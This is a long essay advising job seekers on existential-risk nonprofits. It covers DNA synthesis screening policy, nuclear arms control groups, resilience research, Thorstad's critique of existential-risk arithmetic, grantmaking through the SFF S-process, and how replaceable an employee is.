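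The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which opened in 1998, studies policy on both prevention and response. It also runs exercises in which officials practise making decisions during an imaginary outbreak. As part of a school of public health, it covers natural epidemics as well as engineered ones.

### How DNA synthesis screening works

Anyone can write out a DNA sequence on a computer, but most laboratories buy the physical DNA from a company, which can screen the order before making it. The head of one such company describes the steps in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The company compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, staff investigate the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use, then decide whether to make the DNA.

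Screening fails if a customer refused by one supplier can buy from another. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen privately. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win customers. This is why Gammack, the company head, wants Congress to make screening compulsory.

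Nonprofits try to get suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders for dangerous material. IBBIS offers a free screening tool, the Common Mechanism, which removes one of the costs. However, *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a 2024 paper on the tool, concludes that suppliers need further incentives to adopt it, particularly outside the United States. So nonprofits also press for rules. A rule lowers the risk only if officials adopt it, a regulator checks that suppliers' screening works, and the screening catches or deters someone who would otherwise have obtained dangerous material.

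The biggest recent success is the national DNA screening policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, will test the screening software. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

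The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it doesn't cover buyers without federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law that covers the whole market. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST can do its part only if it has the budget.

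It is unclear how much of this nonprofits achieved. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), staff at the biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio, thanked "champions inside and outside of government" in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, but didn't name them. They also announced that Alexanian had joined Sentinel to lead its DNA security programme. She had spent several years building an open-source screening tool, persuading suppliers to use it and advising on policy. This is evidence of a real contribution, although it comes from her new employer.

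The main ideas behind nucleic acid screening are much older than most of these nonprofits. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces voluntary screening to DNA companies in the early 2000s. In 2006 seven companies formed a consortium to agree on security practices, partly to shape regulation before somebody else designed it badly. That December, a government advisory board recommended that federal funding depend on using compliant suppliers, and the 2026 policy relies on the same idea.

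*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) counts three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 in the four years from 2022. It attributes the increase to the coronavirus pandemic, fears about AI and foreign weapons programmes, industry support for regulation, and years of policy work that had produced usable proposals. Nonprofits contributed to the proposals, but the pandemic was independent of their work, and the United States would probably have adopted some kind of screening rule without them. They may have made the rule arrive sooner or work better, which could still be valuable, but nobody has published enough evidence to determine how much difference they made.

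Screening may also become less useful. Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that recent technical advances have made some screening inadequate, and they say they would drop interventions they have long supported if circumstances required. For now, they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Their plan also requires securing benchtop machines, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on that full-time. A capable person who did might contribute more than another analyst writing about the November policy.

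### Nuclear risk

The main nuclear nonprofits do different kinds of work. Scientists from the atomic bomb project founded the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in 1945. In this field, FAS is best known for estimating how many warheads each country has. Governments keep many of these numbers secret, so FAS analysts piece them together from satellite images, budgets and official statements. FAS also works on general science policy, and many of its jobs don't involve nuclear weapons.

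The Arms Control Association, founded in 1971, is a small Washington group that publishes the magazine *Arms Control Today* and argues for treaties and other limits on weapons. Ploughshares makes grants to groups working on nuclear issues, so it has few jobs for researchers. The media owner Ted Turner and former senator Sam Nunn started NTI in 2001. It combines research with practical projects and private talks between officials. All of these groups have competed for less money since the MacArthur Foundation, once a leading funder, left the field.

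It helps job seekers in nuclear policy to ask which path to war a role addresses. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues contrast two. In one, a country wrongly believes missiles are on the way because its warning system is faulty, and launches its own. In the other, a conventional war escalates until someone deliberately uses nuclear weapons. Better warning systems and longer decision times help prevent a launch based on a false alarm, while preventing escalation depends more on diplomacy and on keeping the larger powers from fighting at all.

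### How a nuclear group tries to change a government decision

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, is a good case to follow because the Senate's vote on it was recorded. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. President Obama signed it in April 2010, but he needed approval from two thirds of the senators voting, which was more than the Democrats could provide alone.

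A nonprofit that wanted the treaty therefore had to start by listing the undecided Republican senators and finding out what worried each of them. Some doubted that inspectors would catch Russian cheating, and others feared that the treaty would restrict American missile defence. Analysts wrote short answers to these objections and briefed the senators' aides. Campaigners looked for retired generals, former officials from Republican administrations and others whom a Republican senator would trust more than an arms control group. They also tried to place supportive articles in newspapers in the senator's home state. All of this had to happen before the senator took a public position, because politicians rarely like to reverse one.

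The Senate approved New START on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. Ploughshares had funded and helped coordinate the groups campaigning for the treaty, and the Arms Control Association was among its most active supporters.

Their share of the credit is hard to establish because any of several other influences could have won the same votes. The White House lobbied heavily for the treaty, and military leaders and several former Republican secretaries of state supported it. The administration also promised roughly $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear weapons, as some Republicans had demanded.

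The margin also makes it harder to credit the campaigners with the result. The treaty needed 65 of the 97 votes cast and got 71, so a group that had changed two senators' minds wouldn't have changed the outcome. But senators watch one another, and a few early commitments may have made it safer for the rest to join. We can't tell from the vote count whether this happened.

It's also debatable how much the treaty lowered existential risk, since both countries could still have killed hundreds of millions of people with the weapons it allowed. The inspections probably helped more than the limits, because a government that knows what its rival has is less likely to assume the worst in a crisis. But Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026, which shows that people have to keep defending an achievement like this.

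NTI clearly helped create an international reserve of reactor fuel. In 2006 it offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett towards the reserve, on condition that governments added $100 million. They did, and the reserve opened in Kazakhstan in 2017. Countries that can count on buying fuel have less reason to build their own uranium enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs. Nobody knows whether any country has decided against enrichment because of the reserve.

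### Groups that work on several risks

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge brings together researchers from different subjects to study extinction risks and how they are connected. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London advises the British government on AI, biosecurity and how ministries prepare for extreme risks. It has to fit its proposals to decisions that officials are already making. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a very small American think tank, studies how to assess and manage several catastrophic risks together.

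ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, works almost entirely on resilience. A large volcanic eruption, an asteroid or the smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. ALLFED studies food that people could still produce in those conditions, such as seaweed, crops that tolerate cold, and sugar made from wood in converted paper mills. For these foods to feed people, governments would have to include them in their plans, and after the disaster companies would have to convert factories quickly and countries would have to keep trading. Researchers can't test whether countries would cooperate while their own people were hungry, though they can test a recipe or a converted machine.

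Scientists disagree about how much a nuclear war would cool the planet, because this depends on how much soot the fires produce and how high it rises. If the cooling would be mild, ALLFED's work matters less for nuclear war, though it would still help after a huge volcanic eruption.

There is a similar dispute about shelters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a proposal for permanently staffed underground refuges that could survive without outside help. They also cite a counterargument that new shelters would add little, since isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already make it hard for a catastrophe to reach everyone. A resilience project adds protection only if it helps in cases where those people would not survive or could not rebuild.

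### How these jobs differ from jobs at AI nonprofits

Many biosecurity and nuclear employers are decades older than the typical AI safety group, and they tend to hire more conventionally. A self-taught programmer with a good project can sometimes get a research job in AI safety, but it is much harder to get a job running a sequencing laboratory without a biology degree. Policy posts often ask for a master's degree in public health, security studies or a similar subject. An AI engineer who wants to switch fields may do best in a role where programming is the scarce skill, such as building screening software or analysing sequencing data.

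Government experience also counts for more. A former official knows which office writes a rule, when it accepts comments and who can block it. Officials may also speak more frankly to someone they once worked with. The preference can frustrate newcomers, but it makes sense when an organisation's plan depends on influencing a ministry or a Senate committee.

Some nuclear and biodefence jobs require a security clearance, which lets a person see classified information. In the United States, an agency or an employer with classified work has to sponsor applicants, who normally have to be citizens. Most nonprofits have no classified work, so their staff with clearances usually got them in earlier government or contractor jobs. A clearance can also be a disadvantage for an analyst whose job is to inform the public, because people who have held one may need to submit their writing for government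 review before they publish it.

### Whether the existential-risk framing matters

Many people at these organisations have reasons for their work other than existential risk. A nuclear analyst may care about international law or the victims of past tests, and a public health researcher may want to prevent the next influenza pandemic. Such work, like the crisis hotlines between nuclear powers, can lower existential risk even if the people doing it don't describe it that way.

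Work on smaller dangers can also lower extinction risk indirectly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a regional war, which could damage the international cooperation needed to deal with larger threats even if it never spread. The argument has some merit, but supporters of almost any good cause could make a similar one.

How an organisation frames the risk matters most when it chooses between projects. A centre that wants to save the most lives in likely outbreaks might spend its next grant on hospital planning for influenza. A centre focused on extinction might spend it on respirators that would work against a pathogen far deadlier than any in recent history. Both choices are reasonable, but over ten years they would lead to very different work. ALLFED's research on producing food without sunlight would seem eccentric to an organisation that planned only for ordinary famines.

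How much this affects a post depends on how much its holder gets to decide. A programme director who cares about extinction can redirect several people's work, even if nobody else there shares that concern, as long as the board and funders allow it. A laboratory technician mostly works on what someone else has chosen. Before accepting a junior post, it helps to ask which projects the team recently turned down and why, since the answer is probably a better guide to its priorities than the mission statement.

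## Judging whether an organisation's work lowers the risk

An organisation can do excellent work on a risk that hardly needs more people, so it makes sense to compare risks before comparing employers.

### Comparing risks

People in the field usually multiply three estimates: a problem's scale, its tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and its neglectedness (how little effort it gets now). 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, defines the terms in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* so that their product is the good one more person would do:

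(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person) = good done ÷ extra person

The percentage solved and the percentage increase each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. Suppose that solving a problem completely would be worth a million units of good, or 10,000 units for each 1% solved. If doubling the field's resources would solve 5% of the problem, each 1% increase in resources would solve about 0.05%. In a field of 200 people, one more person is a 0.5% increase, and so would add 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 250 units. In a field of 20,000 where doubling would still solve 5%, the same person would add 2.5 units.

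By the headcounts given earlier, one more person enlarged the AI safety field by 0.25% in 2022 and by about 0.09% in 2025. AI risk is therefore less neglected than in 2022, but working on it could still be a better choice now if the work has become more tractable.

Tractability is the hardest of the three to estimate because it requires predicting the future. Nobody has solved a problem like AI risk before, so any estimate is mostly a judgement. How broadly a problem is defined also affects how it compares with others. 80,000 Hours points out that "combating malaria" will look better than "global health", because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. Comparing DNA synthesis screening with the whole of AI risk is misleading for the same reason.

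Rough numbers still help, because people judge scale badly without them. 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* describes a study in which people were willing to pay about as much to save 2,000 birds from oil spills as to save 200,000.

80,000 Hours' *Working at effective nonprofits* claims that working on some problem areas is hundreds of times more effective than working on others, so the choice of area will often matter more than everything else about a job. 80,000 Hours' scores for problem areas imply differences of up to 10,000 times, but it doesn't believe the differences are that large, because a very high score may just reflect a mistake and work on an unpromising problem sometimes turns out to be useful.

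80,000 Hours treats a difference of three points or less on its scale, a factor of up to about 30, as a close call. If engineered pandemics and AI are within a factor of ten of each other, a job seeker can't use the method to choose between them and should probably decide based on the quality of the particular employers.

### Thorstad's three objections

Much of the supposed advantage of existential-risk work comes from the number of people who might live in the future. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for a billion years, or about 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 10⁸ (100 million) lives in expectation.

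The philosopher David Thorstad challenged calculations like this in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), which the journal *Ethics* published as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024). Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that a future with more happy people is better, but disputes the sums.

His first objection is that Bostrom uses cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at any time over a long period, when people can mostly affect the risk in their own century. If the risk in each century is r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. At a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving 100 centuries and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000. Bostrom's scenario lasts ten million centuries. The risk must fall below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a 1 in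 100 million chance of lasting that long. Many people in the field put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. Bostrom's small reduction in cumulative risk therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century, mostly in centuries that nobody alive today can reliably influence.

Thorstad also objects that these calculations ignore background risk, the dangers a project leaves in place. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, preventing a pandemic that would otherwise cause extinction gives it an average of only four more centuries before something else does. If the risk is 1% per century, the average gain is 99 centuries. Thorstad applied this objection to a well-known 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut biological extinction risk by 1% of its current level. The table uses one of their three models.

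| Assumptions | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18 to $50 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, biological risk cut in every century | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, biological risk cut in this century only | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| Total risk of 1% per century, biological risk cut in this century only | $1,800 to $5,000 |

The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, while governments are often willing to spend tens of thousands. On most of these assumptions, the programme would be a reasonable use of public money, but a donation would do much more good if it bought malaria nets. The more dangerous someone thinks the world is, the less benefit they should expect from removing any one danger.

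The background-risk objection also affects the choice between existential risks. A commenter in the forum thread *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David...* notes that tracking asteroids looks less valuable to someone who expects very powerful AI within a few decades. By then, AI may have caused a catastrophe or become able to deal with asteroids itself.

The third objection is that estimates of future population like Bostrom's are based on how many people a planet could support, while demographers base theirs on how many children people are likely to have. Fertility is already below replacement level in most rich countries. In one projection that Thorstad cites, it settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. That is about a millionth of the future population that the philosopher William MacAskill has described.

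### Replies to Thorstad

Most replies rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis, that risk is high now but will later fall to a very low level and stay there. In a comment on Thorstad's blog version of the paper, one reader proposed a model with ten centuries at a 10% risk each, followed by a risk of one in a million per century. Humanity then has a 35% chance of surviving the dangerous period, and the expected future contains about 350 trillion lives. Cutting this century's risk from 10% to 9.9% adds nearly 400 billion expected lives. The reader thought the hypothesis at least 5% likely, and at 5% the expected gain is still about 19 billion lives.

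The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a more extreme version of this argument in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025). He allows a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable and a 10% chance that humanity survives long enough to achieve it, which together divide the value of preventing a catastrophe by 100. He argues that this hardly matters when some estimates of the future population, counting digital minds, run to 10⁵². He treats falling fertility in the same way, arguing that even a 1% chance of a huge population would be enough to make preventing a catastrophe very valuable.

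In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad answers that people need evidence before they assign a strange claim a probability as high as 1%. The time of perils hypothesis combines several strong claims, including that risk will fall ten-thousandfold or more and stay low for perhaps a million years. Most of the countless other dramatic stories about the future must have tiny probabilities, because they can't all be true. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that people reasonably differ about what is implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad can't simply treat his own starting point as the default.

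No data will settle this dispute soon, but a job seeker can avoid most of it by counting only people who are alive now. With about eight billion people on Earth, cutting the chance of imminent extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* similarly argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more public spending on catastrophic risks. If a job looks worthwhile only after multiplying by 10¹⁶ future lives, the applicant needs a view on whether Thorstad is right. For other jobs, it matters more whether the organisation can reduce the risk at all.

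### Criteria for a nonprofit

80,000 Hours looks for six things in a nonprofit job. The organisation should work on an urgent problem, run a promising programme, be able to grow, have a strong team and need staff more than money. The applicant should also suit the role. A job doesn't have to do well on all six.

The requirement that an organisation have a promising programme changes most for existential risk. 80,000 Hours accepts either strong evidence of cost-effectiveness, as with malaria nets, or a test of something new that could prove very cost-effective. A malaria charity can measure its effect by comparing villages that have nets with villages that don't, but nobody can compare worlds with and without METR to measure its effect on existential risk.

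Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens reveals little about whether an organisation's work lowers the risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic is 0.5% a year, and a biosecurity charity would halve it if its methods work. The chance of 20 years without such a pandemic is about 95% if the methods work and about 90% if they don't. Someone who was 50% confident at the start that the methods work should be about 51% confident after 20 safe years.

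For programmes that can't be tested, 80,000 Hours also accepts strong theoretical reasons to expect a large benefit, and gives AI safety research as an example. Most existential-risk nonprofits have to qualify this way. Almost any group can produce a theory, so the theory should at least name the people who have to act and explain why they would.

80,000 Hours estimates that having no evidence of effectiveness cuts a programme's expected impact by a factor of two to ten. It is more useful to apply this penalty when an existential-risk group has no evidence even for the early steps of its plan, such as when nobody outside the organisation has tried its safety tool, than when it only lacks measured outcomes. Nearly every existential-risk group lacks measured outcomes, so penalising that can't help anyone choose between them.

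Growth is a less reliable sign here than in global health. A training course may be able to teach ten times as many students, but once a policy group has persuaded the official who is drafting a rule, ten more analysts may add little. 80,000 Hours also warns that expanding an unproven programme wastes resources and can easily do harm. The criteria on staff, hiring and personal fit apply as they do elsewhere, though an organisation with good staff can still have a bad plan.

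### What can stand in for outcomes

When outcomes can't be measured, the best evidence is a result that would have been unlikely if the work were useless. For a policy group, that could be a law or company policy that matches its proposal in timing and detail. A shared idea isn't enough, because several groups often propose the same thing, and the main idea behind the 2026 DNA screening policy was 20 years old. If a charity published an unusual definition in March and the same definition appeared in a bill in June, the charity probably influenced the bill. An official saying so without the charity present is even stronger evidence.

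For a technical group, whether companies use its work matters more than how often researchers cite it. Researchers cite one another for many reasons, but a company's engineers rarely spend weeks installing a safeguard they consider pointless. The strongest evidence is that the group's work changed a decision, such as when a developer delays a release because of a test the nonprofit designed. Companies seldom publish this, so an applicant may have to ask the people who use the method.

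Forecasts are easier to score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and one who gave it 50% scores 0.25. The average score over many forecasts is most informative when compared with that of a simple rule, such as assuming that the current trend will continue.

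Scenarios are harder to score because they contain many claims of different importance. In a 2021 scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, anticipated American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. This is a good reason to take his later work seriously, although one successful scenario may be partly luck. Even accurate forecasts help only if someone acts on them.

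Independent reviews can cover things outsiders don't see, such as failed projects and what former participants say in private. But the organisation under review often pays for them. For example, AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess its impact. A commissioned review is still much better than none, but an applicant can reasonably ask what data the reviewers saw and whether the organisation could have stopped them from publishing.

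Organisations advertise the evidence that flatters them. A group that tried 20 policy proposals and saw one adopted may describe only that one on its website. It helps to ask the staff about a project that failed and what they changed afterwards. Counting successes can also distort the work, because a group that promises its funders three adopted policies a year has a reason to choose easy ones.

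### Multiplying the steps

Putting a rough probability on each step of a theory of change shows where the plan is weak. Suppose a nonprofit is developing a test to detect AI models that hide dangerous abilities, and the research has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, there is a 20% chance that a leading developer adopts the test. If a developer adopts it, there is a 10% chance that it stops a dangerous release that would otherwise have gone ahead. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

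The last number is the smallest, but asking about it in an interview is of little use, because it depends on what future models are like and how companies behave under pressure, and the interviewer knows little more about that than the applicant does. It is reasonable to ask whether the research will succeed, but a good answer might change the 50% estimate only to 40% or 70%, which would keep the total between 0.8% and 1.4%.

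Adoption is the most useful step to ask about, because the staff should already know a lot about it and the answer could change the estimate greatly. Useful questions include whether any developer has tried an early version, who there wants it, and what it would cost them to run. If a developer's safety team is already testing it, the 20% chance of adoption might become 60%, which raises the total to 3%. If nobody at the nonprofit has spoken to a developer, 2% might be fairer, which cuts the total to 0.1%, a thirtieth of the higher estimate.

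Each step's probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. A developer is much more likely to adopt a test that works than a test in general, so using the probability for tests in general would count the doubt about whether the test works twice. Multiplying many steps together can also mislead by making any plan look hopeless, since ten steps with a 90% chance each give only 35%. Organisations often have more than one route to success. A test that no developer adopts might still persuade a regulator, and that route needs its own calculation.

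### Counting possible harm

An estimate that includes only success and failure leaves out the chance of making things worse. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good, a 10% chance of doing four units of harm and a 30% chance of changing nothing. Its expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.2. Someone who forgot the harm would estimate 0.6, which is three times as high. If the chance of harm were 15%, the expected value would be zero.

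At AI nonprofits, the most common worry is that safety work speeds up AI development. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, helped develop it, and it later made ChatGPT much more useful and therefore easier to sell. Christiano has argued that holding the technique back would mostly have delayed progress for a while and made it more sudden later. Critics think even a short delay would have been valuable.

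Staff can also take their expertise elsewhere. In April 2025 three former Epoch AI researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can learn to do jobs. Its stated aim is to automate all work. Critics complained that the founders had built their reputations at a nonprofit with funding from donors worried about AI, and were now helping to speed up its development. The founders argue that automation would make people vastly richer, that people alive today would lose a great deal from delay, and that competition will bring automation anyway.

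Epoch can't control what people do after they leave, and governments need good data on AI whoever collects it. Mechanize's effect is uncertain, because AI developers can build such training environments themselves or buy them from its competitors. Still, if several senior people leave a small organisation to do something its donors feared, an estimate of the organisation's impact should include that, whether or not the organisation is to blame. An applicant can look up where staff from the past few years now work.

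In biology, information can be dangerous. In 2018, researchers at the University of Alberta published a paper on how they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA. Supporters said the work could lead to a better vaccine and proved to governments that the threat was real. Critics said it made smallpox easier to recreate. A biosecurity charity faces a smaller version of this problem whenever it describes a gap in DNA screening, since the report may help people exploit the gap as well as close it. A careful employer gives someone the authority to review such work and block its publication.

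The problem is worse when many groups can each act alone. Suppose ten groups discover the same risky idea, which would do harm if anyone published it. If each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would help, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. If the groups agreed to publish only with a majority in favour, the chance would fall to about 1 in 7,000. In practice, groups read the same blogs and make some of the same mistakes, so voting would help less than this. It could also suppress good ideas that only a few people understand. But a group that never consults outsiders before taking a risky step is probably taking too many risks.

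A nonprofit can also do harm by making a dangerous company look responsible. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and its head joined OpenAI's board. The funder hoped to influence how OpenAI handled safety. Critics say the partnership reassured talented people who might otherwise have stayed away. Evaluators run a similar risk when a developer names them in a safety report, since readers may assume a narrow test covered the whole model. An applicant can ask whether the evaluator's contract lets it publicly correct the developer's description of its work.

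People in the field often disagree even about whether a kind of work helps. In the forum thread on Thorstad, a commenter says people widely disagree about whether accelerating "safe" AI research increases or reduces risk. For such work, an applicant should honestly estimate the probability that it increases risk, even if everyone at the organisation considers that probability negligible. The staff joined because they thought the work was good, so their agreement is weak evidence.

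### How professional evaluators decide

Grantmakers face the same questions with more information, but they have less time per organisation than one might expect. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and other donors on which projects to support. It uses a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process".

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that evaluators, called recommenders, draw a curve for each application showing how much good each further dollar would do (a marginal utility function). In the simplest version, a recommender specifies the value of the first dollar and the amount at which further money becomes worthless. The recommenders then read each other's notes, discuss the applications and adjust their curves. Funders draw similar curves for the recommenders,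 based on how much they trust each one's judgement. A computer then allocates the money in small steps, each time to the best remaining use.

Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to a think tank at 10 and the first dollar to a research lab at 6. The value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $500,000 for the think tank and $300,000 for the lab. If the recommender has $300,000 to give, the first $200,000 goes to the think tank, because until then its next dollar is worth more than the lab's first. After that, the next dollar is worth the same at either, so they split the remaining $100,000 equally. The think tank ends up with $250,000 and the lab with $50,000, but this doesn't mean the recommender thought the lab was five times worse.

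The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process deliberately favours projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that everyone mildly likes, according to the fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* (2022). This helps unusual projects that a committee would reject, but a project may also receive a grant because one recommender is enthusiastic, even though several others have doubts.

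The choice of recommenders therefore matters a great deal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve recommenders in three groups, including three people who stayed anonymous. The main group included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, both leaders of MIRI, and other people would surely have ranked a proposal for an international halt differently. Mowshowitz, another recommender that year, gave training programmes a low priority, so a rejected programme might still have been very good.

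In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes how little time recommenders had in the 2026 round. SFF expected each of them to spend 30 hours, but more than 200 applications remained after a preliminary filter, which left under nine minutes for each. Mowshowitz already knew many of the applicants and spent more than 30 hours, as he always has, but he still felt "starved for time". He says nobody could keep that many applications in their head and that the process "was clearly breaking down". He wrote of earlier rounds that he had no way to investigate every promising application seriously and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

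Another 2026 recommender was more critical in *SFF is very suboptimal*, which calls the process slow and bad for applicants and recommenders but the funding decisions moderately good. It says the decisions probably achieved more than half of what a better system could have done with the same budget. Mowshowitz accepted the specific criticisms and remained positive overall. Both insiders judged the grants against their own views, because nobody can yet measure how much the grants reduced risk.

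Lightcone Commons, a newer funding platform that Oliver Habryka announced in 2026, also uses the S-process but doesn't require evaluators to consider every application. They can concentrate on subjects they know, so they should judge each project better. Applicants will still have a strong incentive to oversell themselves, which is the other difficulty Habryka describes.

A grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) shows that at least one informed person found the plan credible and thought more money would help. This is useful evidence that the organisation is serious, especially if the recommender knows the subject and has published their reasons, but it is weak evidence that the work lowers the risk. Several grants from one round don't count as several independent opinions, because the recommenders discuss the applications with one another.

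A funder's rejection is even harder to interpret. The organisation may have a bad plan, enough money already, or a good plan that nobody had time to understand. Mowshowitz omits any group he considers a poor use of further donations from his public guide without saying so, but he also omits groups because he never looked at them or the list was already too long. An applicant who spends a weekend reading an organisation's work and talks to two people who have used that work may well have examined the organisation for longer than some of the people who decided whether to fund it.

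## How much one more employee adds

An employee's counterfactual impact is usually smaller than their total output, which is everything they achieve in the job. The difference depends largely on their replaceability, meaning how close someone else would have come to doing the job as well.

In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) express this as a ratio. Suppose a surgeon performs 100 operations that each save a life, but other surgeons would have saved 90 of those patients. The surgeon's counterfactual impact is 10 lives out of 100, so the ratio is 10%. They call this ratio the "replaceability factor" and admit that the name is confusing, since someone impossible to replace scores 100%.

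MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, argues that every moral theory should count making a difference as one important consideration, including theories that don't judge actions purely by their results. He also argues that it is often the dominant consideration in career choice.

### The simple argument against taking a popular job

The simple replaceability argument has three premises and a conclusion:

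1. Many capable people apply for the post.
2. If the person with the offer declines, the employer will hire the runner-up.
3. The runner-up would do the job nearly as well.
4. So accepting the job changes little.

Applicants have good reason to believe that the competition is strong. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, writes that every new role on 80,000 Hours' job board seems to attract hundreds of people with top credentials. *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, a sceptical forum post, suggests that people who doubt their fit should save themselves the trouble of applying. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the best ways to help others. Many existential-risk nonprofits grew out of it.)

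80,000 Hours once promoted the replaceability argument, partly to encourage people to take well-paid jobs and donate. It later apologised and, in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), admitted that it had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view, had been slow to correct it, and may have put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including its own. The argument shows only that counterfactual impact is smaller than it looks, and even half of a very large impact is large.

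The possibility that someone else would do the job better is a poor reason not to apply, because the employer makes that comparison. If there is a better candidate, that person will usually get the offer, and the applicant will have lost only the time spent applying.

### How far ahead the best applicant is

Whether the runner-up would do nearly as well as the person hired depends on how much ability varies among applicants. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated random applicants and compared the best two. If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between them soon settles at about 0.3 standard deviations as the pool grows. (A standard deviation measures spread, and about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above average.) If ability follows a log-normal distribution, as income roughly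 does, a few people are far better than the rest, and the gap can grow as more people apply because a larger pool is more likely to include one of them.

An invented example makes the difference clearer. A middling applicant produces 10 units of work. In a "narrow" job, each standard deviation of ability adds 2 units, while in a "wide" job it doubles output. These are typical results for the best two applicants:

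| Number of applicants | Narrow job: best and runner-up | Wide job: best and runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.0 and 14.3 | 57 and 44 |
| 1,000 | 16.5 and 15.9 | 95 and 77 |

In the wide job, the employer gets about 13 fewer units without the best applicant if there are 100 applicants, and about 18 fewer if there are 1,000. So fierce competition doesn't by itself make the best applicant easy to replace. But even in the wide job, the runner-up would do around four fifths as much as the best applicant.

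Nobody knows how much output varies between workers in most nonprofit jobs. 80,000 Hours cites evidence that output is normally distributed even in complex jobs such as medicine, but suspects that it varies much more in research. Applicants may also differ less than people in general, because people who would be terrible at the job don't apply and overqualified people look for more senior roles.

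Employers also misjudge candidates. If different interviewers would have picked someone else, some of the chosen candidate's apparent lead is luck. When 80,000 Hours added errors of judgement to its model, the gaps between candidates shrank.

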